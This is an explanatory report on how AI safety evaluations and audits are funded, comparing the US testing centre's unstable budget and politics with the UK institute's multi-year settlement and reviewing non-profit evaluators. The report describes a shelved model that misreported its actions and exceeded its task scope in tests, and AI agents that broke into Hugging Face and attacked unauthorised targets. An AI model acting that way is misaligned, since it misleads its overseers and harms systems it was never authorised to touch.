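# Stable funding for AI safety evaluations and audits

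## What AI evaluations and audits are, and how they are paid for

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. An AI audit is an outside check of whether a developer (a company that builds and releases AI models) describes its models and practices accurately, and whether those models and practices meet a stated standard. Both inform deployment decisions, which are decisions to release, restrict, delay or withhold a model.

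The range of tests is wide. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new model, in November. It has separate groups of tests for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and the model's ability to improve AI systems, as well as chapters on safeguards. An auditor instead asks whether the developer tested the same version that it sells and whether it left out a bad result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for checking a single claim and "evaluation" more loosely than here, for any measurement of a model or the company behind it. Its definition of an audit requires both, along with deep access to information that the company keeps private.

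Developers do much of this work themselves. Third-party evaluators, which test models they did not build, include non-profits such as METR and government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom. Brundage and colleagues note that the two government institutes have found problems before release that developers then fixed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in stating that AI safety claims still rest "entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies pick.

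### A release that turned on a test

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. It dropped the plan in late September because of concerns researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in the tests than its predecessor. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After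 Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

This case is fairly good evidence that a test result can stop a product a company badly wants to sell, because OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to interpret the results favorably. But OpenAI ran the tests, paid for them, set the standard for passing and made the decision. If it had cut its testing budget in August, few people outside the company could have known what the missing tests would have found.

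### What the money buys

Much of the funding pays for people. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and they expect some organisations will have to subcontract or form consortia to cover all four.

Evaluators must also pay for computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gives an unusually complete account of the costs for one benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The benchmark tests mathematical ability using 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, but a long test of a dangerous skill runs up costs in the same way. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A full run therefore costs at most $20,400 (68 × $300), and Epoch puts the actual cost at roughly $20,000.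 GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none.

Epoch then made further attempts with Astra on larger budgets. It spent over $220,000 across all attempts, and Astra solved five problems at least once. Solutions to the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each. Epoch also varied the setup and the number of attempts, so money was not the only difference, and it does not count these results towards the model's score. Still, a tester with $20,000 would have reported that Astra could solve only two of these problems. If the test had been for a dangerous skill, such as breaking into power stations, that report would have understated the danger.

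Those figures leave out wages. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the 68 from 652 open ones and checked the statements that an AI system had translated into the test's formal language. A computer program then checks the proofs. Grading takes much more labour when no program can do this. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a similar project, First Proof, in which a pool of thirty expert referees read 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. The organisers must repeat the refereeing for every new system.

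Access is harder to buy, because the developer decides whether to grant it. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its work from within. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may receive, depending on the task: checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in its training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. An evaluator has to pay people who can interpret this material and keep it secure. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it has not approved in advance. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for such arrangements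 exist yet.

Finally, money pays for new tests, because old ones become less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, another of Epoch's sets of hard mathematical problems, which leaves almost no room to show that the next model is better. Once a test's questions and answers are public, they can also end up in the data on which developers train later models, and a high score may then reflect memory. New tests are also needed when incidents reveal risks that nobody was measuring. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. By OpenAI's own figures, an older model without its production safeguards attacked something other than the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so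 in none. Weeks later the next version of Astra fell short on staying within scope, which is a good reason to test every version.

### Why an interruption costs more than the sum withheld

If a team of ten evaluators loses its funding for three months, it loses the money for 30 person-months of work. If four people take other jobs in the meantime, and each post takes six months to fill after the money returns, the team loses another 24 person-months, plus the time newcomers need to learn the work. These numbers are invented, and the team would lose less if all its staff waited. But when people leave, the team can also lose much of the knowledge that makes a test work, such as why they threw out a certain question or which odd result turned out to be a software fault.

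Funding gaps also damage series of results that compare models over time. Adamczewski and Bloom can compare models because every model attempts the same problems, under the same budget and in the same conditions. Changing the test breaks the comparison until somebody reruns the older models. Tests change even when funding is steady. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) shows that Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, so scores on the old and new versions do not measure quite the same thing. A funded team can publish both versions and retest the models, but if a team closes, developers may have withdrawn the models it missed by the time it reopens.

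Tests can become less useful even when nobody is using them. All 68 Erdős problems in Epoch AI's test were open in August 2026. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many at once when OpenAI released more than 700 proofs. This has not affected scores so far, because every model Epoch had tested that had a public training cutoff was trained on data from before the solutions appeared. For later models, Epoch can filter out the solved problems, which would leave 51. An evaluator who paused work for those three months would have returned to a test a quarter smaller. Audit findings can go out of date even faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

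### Reliability, continuity and independence

Reliability is how far one can trust a finding. It depends on having enough tests, running them competently and knowing the likely error. The Erdős benchmark does well here, and its main error is known. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in the required formal language, whereas the proof checker very rarely accepts a false proof. A score of 3% may therefore be too low but is unlikely to be too high.

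Continuity means that the same programme keeps running, with the staff, tests and records needed to compare results over time. Independence means that evaluators can choose what to test, reach a finding and publish it without pressure from the developer or the funder.

A programme can have one of these and lack another. OpenAI's internal testing team has full access to the models and the backing of a rich company, and in September it caught something serious, but it is not independent of OpenAI. An outsider who tests only the public product has plenty of independence but may miss problems that the product doesn't reveal. Testers who are independent of the developers may still not be independent of their funder. The US government's testing centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and now reports informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff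 at the US center for AI safety*.

### Who decides the amount

Seven kinds of funding pay for testing and auditing in AI and in older fields, and some of their names need explaining. A user fee is a charge on a company for having its own product reviewed or its facility inspected. A levy is a compulsory charge on a whole industry, divided among its companies by formula and paid to a common body. Assessed contributions are payments that member states owe an international body by formula. States may also make voluntary contributions, which they can stop at any time.

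| Source of money | Who decides the amount | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly government budget | The legislature | Every year |
| Multi-year settlement | The government, usually through its finance ministry | Every few years |
| Donations | The donor | Grant by grant |
| Developer payments | The developer and the evaluator, by contract | Contract by contract |
| User fees | The legislature or regulator sets the rates; the number of applications or facilities does the rest | Rates usually change yearly or every few years |
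| Levy | The common body or its overseer sets the total, and a formula divides it | Usually every year |
| Assessed contributions | The member states together | Every year or two |

An organisation can have more than one source of funding. A grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences supported Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, but a grant for one benchmark does not pay for an evaluator's other tests.

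In the United States, Congress can approve a programme and still give it no money in the yearly budget. An authorisation is a law that permits spending on a programme, often up to a stated sum. An appropriation is the separate act that provides the money. For example, Congress can authorise $50 million for AI testing and then appropriate $10 million, or nothing.

The federal budget year begins on 1 October, and Congress often hasn't passed a budget by then. It can instead pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually holds agencies at last year's spending and generally bars them from starting new programmes until a budget passes. If a testing team had $10 million last year and is due to receive $20 million this year, it spends about $5 million during a six-month stopgap. It then has six months to spend the remaining $15 million, three times the earlier pace, and it cannot hire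 scarce specialists that fast. If Congress passes neither a budget nor a stopgap, most work that relies on yearly funding has to stop.

### What happens when a test is missing

The damage from a funding cut depends on whether deployment can go ahead without the evaluation. A fail-closed rule blocks deployment when the evaluation is missing, and a fail-open rule lets it proceed. US drug law is broadly fail-closed, because a company may not sell a new drug until the regulator has approved it. In AI, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers have tied deployment decisions to their own capability thresholds. A developer can make such a policy fail-closed, but it can also rewrite the policy.

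Under a fail-closed rule, a model can't be released until it has been evaluated, so a cut to the evaluator's budget creates a queue. Companies complain about the wait, and someone either provides more money or weakens the standard. Under a fail-open rule, a model can be released even if the evaluation isn't finished, so releases stay on schedule and hardly anyone notices the cut.

A funding cut can lead to a bad decision in four ways, the simplest being that testers run fewer tests. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of a hundred, the chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 5% with 300 runs and 37% with 100, so cutting the runs by two thirds makes a miss more than seven times as likely. Either way, testers who miss the behaviour will report that they saw nothing dangerous.

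Periods without funding matter because developers release models so quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, shelved GPT-6.1 at the end of that month and published the safety report for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. An evaluator without money for those eleven weeks would have missed all three models, and under a fail-open rule two of them would have been released without its tests.

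The harm from losing comparability between test results is harder to notice. A decision-maker often wants to know whether a new model is riskier than the one already on sale. If the evaluator has switched to a cheaper test, or a new team runs the old test differently, a change in the score may come from the model or from the test. The developer can then choose whichever explanation supports launching on schedule.

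The remaining danger is pressure to please funders. If an evaluator with three equal funders loses one, it depends on each of the other two for half its income instead of a third. If one of those two is a developer whose models it tests, the evaluator has more to lose from an unwelcome finding. Dave and colleagues note the conflict of interest that can arise when evaluators take money from the companies they evaluate, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the field's independence. This pressure can matter even if nobody falsifies a result. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information, and an evaluator short of money is in a poor position to object.

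## Government AI testing institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom

The United States and the United Kingdom each run a government body that tests advanced AI models, often before developers release them. The UK body is the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The US body started under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 it took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

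Taxpayers fund both bodies, which therefore depend on politicians rather than on the companies whose models they test. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the US government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to the US centre, and that the British institute has no direct regulatory powers either. In practice, a developer can release a model even if these bodies have not tested it or have found problems with it.

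### Ten million dollars a year

The US centre received $10 million for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). It had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The budget documents support the 2026 figure, but only as a maximum. Congress set it in an explanatory statement, which accompanies a spending act and sets out how agencies should divide the money. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million is for the centre. Most accounts omit the "up to", including an April 2026 letter in which the advocacy group ARI and 25 other organisations asked Congress for more money (ARI, 2026).

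NIST's own *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure, $11.0 million as the centre's starting point for 2027, but does not explain the extra million. The centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Transformer adds half of that loan to the appropriation to get about $15 million for 2026. When the loan runs out, the centre will lose a third of that sum unless Congress replaces the money.

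The administration's 2027 budget request would increase NIST's AI budget by $17.0 million and add 34 posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the briefing paper for a July hearing. That is $500,000 a post, assuming the money has to cover computing and other costs as well as pay. As a rough guide, $10 million would support a team of about 20 at that rate.

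NIST's total budget rose from $1,157.0 million to $1,847.1 million in 2026, but $663.2 million of the new total went to projects that individual members of Congress had picked. Without those, NIST's budget grew by about 2%, and funding for its laboratory programmes, which include the centre, fell slightly. NIST also laid off staff in 2025. Its budget tables don't include headcounts, so they could show level funding for the centre even if it had lost experienced testers. The Associated Press reports that people have left the centre but doesn't say how many.

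Funding for fiscal 2026 also came late. The year opened with a 43-day government shutdown, from 1 October to 12 November 2025, according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*. A stopgap funding law followed. President Trump signed the full-year act that covers NIST on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*.

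Two partial shutdowns followed, one lasting four days and the other, at the Department of Homeland Security, lasting 76. Neither should have interrupted the centre's funding, because NIST already had its money for the year. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, warns of a third federal funding lapse in 2026, but it would be the first to affect the centre since November 2025.

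The centre went without a new appropriation for 43 days, or 12% of a year. The effect on testing is harder to establish, because agencies can keep some staff at work during a shutdown and some have money left over from earlier years. The funding gap alone does not show that the centre failed to test a particular model.

### The budget for 2027

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to raise the centre's budget to more than two and a half times its current size. The House Science Committee puts the new total at $27 million, while NIST's slides put it at $28.0 million. The gap seems to come from how each counts the $17.0 million rise in NIST's AI budget. The committee assigns $16.053 million of it to the centre and treats the remaining $0.947 million as an adjustment to the previous year's base, whereas NIST adds the whole rise to the centre's $11.0 million.

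| Fiscal year | US centre | NIST laboratory programmes | NIST total, without members' projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $10m | $857.2m | $1,157.0m |
| 2026, enacted | Up to $10m | $843.9m | $1,183.9m |
| 2027, requested | $27m or $28.0m | $729.2m | $854.0m |
| 2027, House bill | No figure in the committee's summary | $725.4m | $1,025.2m |

The budget request would increase the centre's funding while cutting NIST's laboratory budget by 14%, raising the centre's share of that budget from a little over 1% to nearly 4%. This would require cuts to other NIST programmes, which have supporters in Congress.

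The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would give NIST $1.3 billion, far more than the administration requested. The difference would go to a programme for small manufacturers, which the administration proposed to abolish, and to another round of members' projects. NIST's laboratories would get $3.8 million less than the administration requested, so the bill provides no extra laboratory money to expand the centre.

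None of this is law. By 30 November the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. On 12 November the chair of the Senate's spending committee published her version of the bill that covers NIST, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A continuing resolution that President Trump signed on 2 September keeps agencies funded at 2026 rates until 11 December. It makes exceptions for some programmes, such as disaster relief, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the FY2027 CR Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026).

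Another stopgap funding bill is the most likely next step. The White House budget office has prepared for one that lasts until 31 March 2027, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), while some Democrats want a shorter one because they take control of both chambers in January. The budget office sent Congress a list of programmes that it says can't run on old funding levels for that long. Akin and Trapnell mention submarines, missile defence, a Moon programme and firefighting among the items, but not AI testing.

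If the stopgap runs to the end of March, the centre will spend about $5.5 million in the first half of the fiscal year. If Congress then grants the full $28 million, the centre would have about $22.5 million for the second half, roughly four times as much, and would be recruiting for most of the new posts at once.

### Bills to put the centre into law

Congress has never established the centre by statute, so the commerce secretary was able to change its name and mission in 2025 without a vote. A later secretary could presumably close it.

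The June draft of the US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in late June.

Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks $20 million is too little. At the committee's meeting he proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year and then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He explained that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase.

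Transformer's sources give a different reason. They say House rules barred the bill from authorising more than $20 million, the ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Both accounts could be right. A member can offer an amendment and then withdraw it to argue for more money without putting the bill at risk, and the House Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, had just asked colleagues not to endanger the bill's progress. In July, Obernolte still said about $100 million was needed.

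Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan are sponsoring a wider proposal, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June. According to Transformer, it would also authorise $100 million for the centre, move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. The draft would override many state AI laws, which most Democrats would not accept, so the two sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December Trahan was rewriting a related bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January must start again.

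If H.R. 9363 passed, the spending committees would still decide each year whether to provide the $20 million. Authorisation and appropriation are only loosely connected, as the centre has received its $10 million for three years without an authorising law. For 2027, the administration has requested more than the bill would authorise. Even if Obernolte's bill passed, a general stopgap spending law could hold the centre's funding at 2026 rates.

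A statute could also make the centre harder to abolish, and Transformer argues that the stability might help it recruit. But under the draft, the commerce secretary would choose the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and would need a developer's consent to release information from it. The section would expire five years after enactment. If Congress had passed this text in 2025, it is not clear that it would have prevented any of what happened to the centre in 2026.

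### The centre's year

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, became the centre's director, but the White House forced him out after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted once they realised he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration at the time. Chris Fall, who had headed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him.

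In May an announcement that the centre would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, and the department did not explain why. A Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, later attributed the removal to White House officials who were finishing an executive order on AI.

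The same report first revealed that in June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the executive order into effect. The centre went on testing and sharing results inside government. The halt was supposed to cover a transition period, but the Associated Press found in November that publication had still not resumed.

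Also in June, the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5, for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. A testing centre exists to inform such decisions, and the centre seems to have tested one of the models days before the block. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the evaluations had little influence. The centre had just as little influence when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

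Fall resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. That month the White House had left the centre off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official described Fall's appointment as temporary from the start. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director on top of his existing job. In August members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped.

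On 12 October CNA carried a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. According to the report, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously, as did most of the sources for the accounts of the June order, so the details may be incomplete, but the lack of a director and the missing reports can be confirmed publicly.

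### Shortage of money or political control

A bigger budget would have prevented few of these events. The White House removed Burns because of his former employer, according to the Washington Post. The June order withheld assessments that the centre was still paying staff to produce. Two months earlier, the administration had asked Congress for $5 million for work that included publishing evaluations of frontier models, so it still had money for reports and reasons to want them. Gold Eagle's organisers could have included the centre at little cost.

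The centre's size depends on its funding, and much of its difficulty in hiring is due to pay. Kratsios told the House science committee in July that the government struggles to recruit testing specialists because they can easily earn more in private companies. H.R. 9363 would let the commerce secretary pay up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, with salaries as high as the US vice president's. Obernolte also proposed removing the 15-person cap, but withdrew that proposal too.

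The centre has expertise despite its low funding. Transformer reports that many observers rank its technical staff among the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. Low funding is more likely to limit the range of the centre's work. Twenty good people can test a few models closely, but they will struggle to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, Chinese models and autonomous agents in a month when three companies release new systems.

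The two problems also make each other worse. A specialist who takes a pay cut to join the government may reasonably wonder whether the director will soon leave and whether anyone outside will read the results. More money would raise the salary but resolve neither concern. The administration has not explained Fall's resignation, so it is unclear whether either problem contributed to it.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer systems could help attackers. The June order came as officials were giving security agencies a larger role because of models like Mythos. These concerns would justify withholding parts of a report, but they do not easily justify stopping every public assessment for five months, including general comparisons of what different models can do. The Wall Street Journal's sources also saw the order as a contest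 over who would control model testing.

Developers have their own interest in that contest. OpenAI has urged the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities. Such support is unusual from a company under test, but it is weaker evidence of the centre's value than it seems, because OpenAI already had a working relationship with the centre and companies worry that security officials might delay their releases. They may prefer a civilian tester with no power to block a model.

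### Whether closeness to the White House could help

The Associated Press reports that some people welcome the new arrangement, arguing that a place nearer the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. A White House official told the news site The Information, in a report that CNA carried, that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions.

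Events in the first half of 2026 partly support this argument. The centre stayed in a civilian agency and had little say over Mythos, Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, because people elsewhere made the decisions. A tester who briefs those people directly has a better chance of being heard. Kratsios, one of the two officials who would oversee the centre's staff, has also said publicly that the centre could use more resources.

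The evidence on funding is weaker. The administration requested a larger budget in April, around the time Lutnick is said to have brought in Kratsios and Cairncross, so it is hard to attribute the request to their involvement. Congress has not granted it. A centre with allies in the White House could easily have been included in the budget office's list of urgent exceptions, but none of the items that Akin and Trapnell report is for AI testing.

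Closeness to government also reduces independence. The other overseer, Cairncross, was among the officials who ordered the halt to publication. Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press does not report a case in which officials changed a result, but outsiders now have no published assessments they could use to check whether the fear is justified.

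### The British settlement

The UK institute's money comes in a multi-year settlement. In June 2025 the government's Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years at once, gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025) published the yearly plan that October:

| Financial year | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
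| Planned budget | £66m | £60m | £60m | £60m | £60m |

The UK institute can plan for staff and tests up to the end of the British financial year in March 2030, while its American counterpart does not yet know its budget for the current year. This is a considerable advantage for a body that wants to hire a specialist on a three-year contract or run the same test on every new model for several years.

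DSIT describes the figures as a guide and reserves the right to move money between years or withdraw it from research that is not delivering what the department expected, so the funding is not guaranteed. A new government could also reopen the whole settlement.

The institute's budget also falls from £66 million to £60 million after the first year and then stays level. If inflation runs at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices (£60 million ÷ 1.02⁴), 16% less than the starting budget. To keep its original purchasing power, the institute would need about £71 million in the final year. Its costs may rise faster than 2% a year because it competes with AI companies for staff. If they rose by 5% a year, £60 million would be worth about £49 million in 2025/26 terms, 25% less than the starting budget.

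A footnote to DSIT's table describes the funding as enough "to maintain current operations" until 2030. Based on the budget figures, even that will probably require savings. Demands on the institute will probably grow, because developers release new models quickly and capable agents take much longer to test. Most of DSIT's other research programmes have growing budgets. Apart from the UK's contributions to EU science programmes, the AI Security Institute is the only item in the table with a lower cash budget at the end of the period than at the start.

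### Six times the money, or eight

Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the US centre's funding, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. Both figures can be right because they cover different funding.

The Associated Press uses the $10 million that the centre receives each year, while Transformer's figure of about $15 million includes half of the loan. The British figure is £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million from 2026/27, or about $88 million and $80 million at an illustrative exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

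| US funding counted | Against £60m | Against £66m |
|---|---|---|
| $10m, appropriation only | 8.0 times | 8.8 times |
| $15m, with this year's share of the loan | 5.3 times | 5.9 times |

The Associated Press's ratio fits the top-left figure in the table and Transformer's fits the bottom-right one, though neither outlet explains its calculation. The lower ratio is a fairer comparison of the money available to spend in fiscal 2026, but the higher one is a better guide to stable funding because the loan will end. If Congress granted the administration's full request of $28 million, the British budget would still be almost three times as large. At $100 million a year, the US centre would have the larger budget.

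### Staff, findings and influence

Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre. It also has five or six times the money, so it probably has more to spend per person. This matters because the computing for a single long test can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

The developers' own safety reports offer the best available comparison of the two bodies' output. According to Transformer, the reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the US centre. This is an imperfect measure of their work because the developers chose what to include, and the US centre may have passed on findings that stayed private, particularly any that touched on national security. Brundage and colleagues credit the US centre, as well as the British institute, with finding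 problems before release.

NDTV reports that the US centre has also published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but has disclosed little about its methods. Counting credits in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports would miss this work.

Comparing the two institutes does not show that Britain's multi-year settlement explains its institute's better record, because the British institute also has far more money, more staff and steadier political support. The American centre's budget has been stable in a narrow sense, at $10 million for three years in a row, but this did little for the centre's continuity, as it lost two directors and its publications over the same period.

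The British institute also has influence while working closely with politicians. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. In 2025 it appointed a former head of AI at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its findings inform regulators' work. Formally, this is close to what supporters of the White House arrangement want for the US centre. The difference is that the public can still see some of the British institute's findings, at least through the developers' reports.

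An institute can also have influence inside government without having influence over a model's release. The findings credited to the British institute show that it can get developers to acknowledge problems, but it has no power to keep a model off the market. In 2026 the American government, whose testing body is the weaker of the two, took a leading developer's models offline, apparently without giving much weight to that body's tests.

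## Non-profit and commercial evaluators of AI models

Private organisations also test advanced AI models, but without a government's budget or authority. Brundage and colleagues list METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the small number that exist. These evaluators often specialise in particular risks, and they depend on developers volunteering to take part. Some rely on donations, while others charge developers or take money from investors.

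### Who funds the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the broadest picture of the field's funding. It examines 75 public system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, and traces the evaluations cited there to the organisations behind them and those organisations' funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations in-house. Other organisations did about 166, or roughly two per card.

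The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' model cards, and some developers fund organisations that help evaluate their models. Most of the funding for outside evaluation comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

The study also tested whether chance could explain this concentration, since random allocation always produces some. In a hypothetical case where 40 grants came at random from 20 funders, each funder would make two on average, but the most active would usually make about five. The researchers compared the real pattern with what random allocation would produce and found significantly more concentration than luck could explain.

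A non-random spread of funding is unsurprising, though, because foundations choose their causes and few have chosen AI testing. The result is good evidence that the pool of funders is small, but it can't show whether any of them has influenced a finding.

The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which METR applies to subjects including funding and its relationships with AI companies. This is ordinary practice and doesn't mean METR hides its donors, but it shows why public documents give an incomplete account. The missing information could bias the findings in either direction, since many small undisclosed donors would make funding less concentrated than it looks, while undisclosed payments from developers would make conflicts of interest worse.

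System cards are also selective, because developers write them. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can promote some findings over others by choosing what to feature in the cards and whom to give access. A researcher who tests a public model and publishes the results independently may never appear in a card. Such work is common. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a separate study of evaluations on subjects such as bias and privacy, drew on 186 developer reports and 248 outside sources. The 68% figure therefore describes the evidence that developers present with a release, and outsiders probably do a larger share of all testing than it suggests.

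### Dependence on one donor

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Erdős benchmark, has received most of its disclosed donations from one grantmaker. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, and those with a stated amount add up to about $50.1 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of that, or about 96%, and the other donors together gave about $2.2 million. Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income is lower, because the $50.1 million omits smaller gifts, a Schmidt Sciences grant with no stated amount and income from contracts.

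Coefficient made its main grants to Epoch in April of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the next one 18 months later, in October 2026. The April 2025 grant was twice the size of the one before, so Coefficient and Epoch may have meant it to last longer. The October 2026 grant was $22.7 million, nearly as much as Coefficient had given Epoch in total before then.

Coefficient doesn't sell AI models, so the main risk of Epoch's reliance on it is that the funding could stop. A donor can change its priorities or lose its money. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 removed about $32 million a year in grants for AI safety. It also attributes 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research to the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The newsletter names no author and its figures are rough, but it notes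 that Coefficient itself has called for more funders in the field.

Some organisations have reduced their financial risk by drawing on several funders. FAR.AI, a research non-profit that also develops evaluations, announced its latest funding in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Part of its expansion will go into workshops and other events, so not all of the money is for testing.

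### METR's donors and the gifts it refuses

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). METR says its first institutional-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street, several pooled funds and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR lists no amounts, so outsiders can't calculate its largest donor's share as they can for Epoch.

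METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* says the organization also refuses donations made by those companies' employees or at their direction. An employee who owns shares in an AI company could lose money if METR publishes a damaging finding about it.

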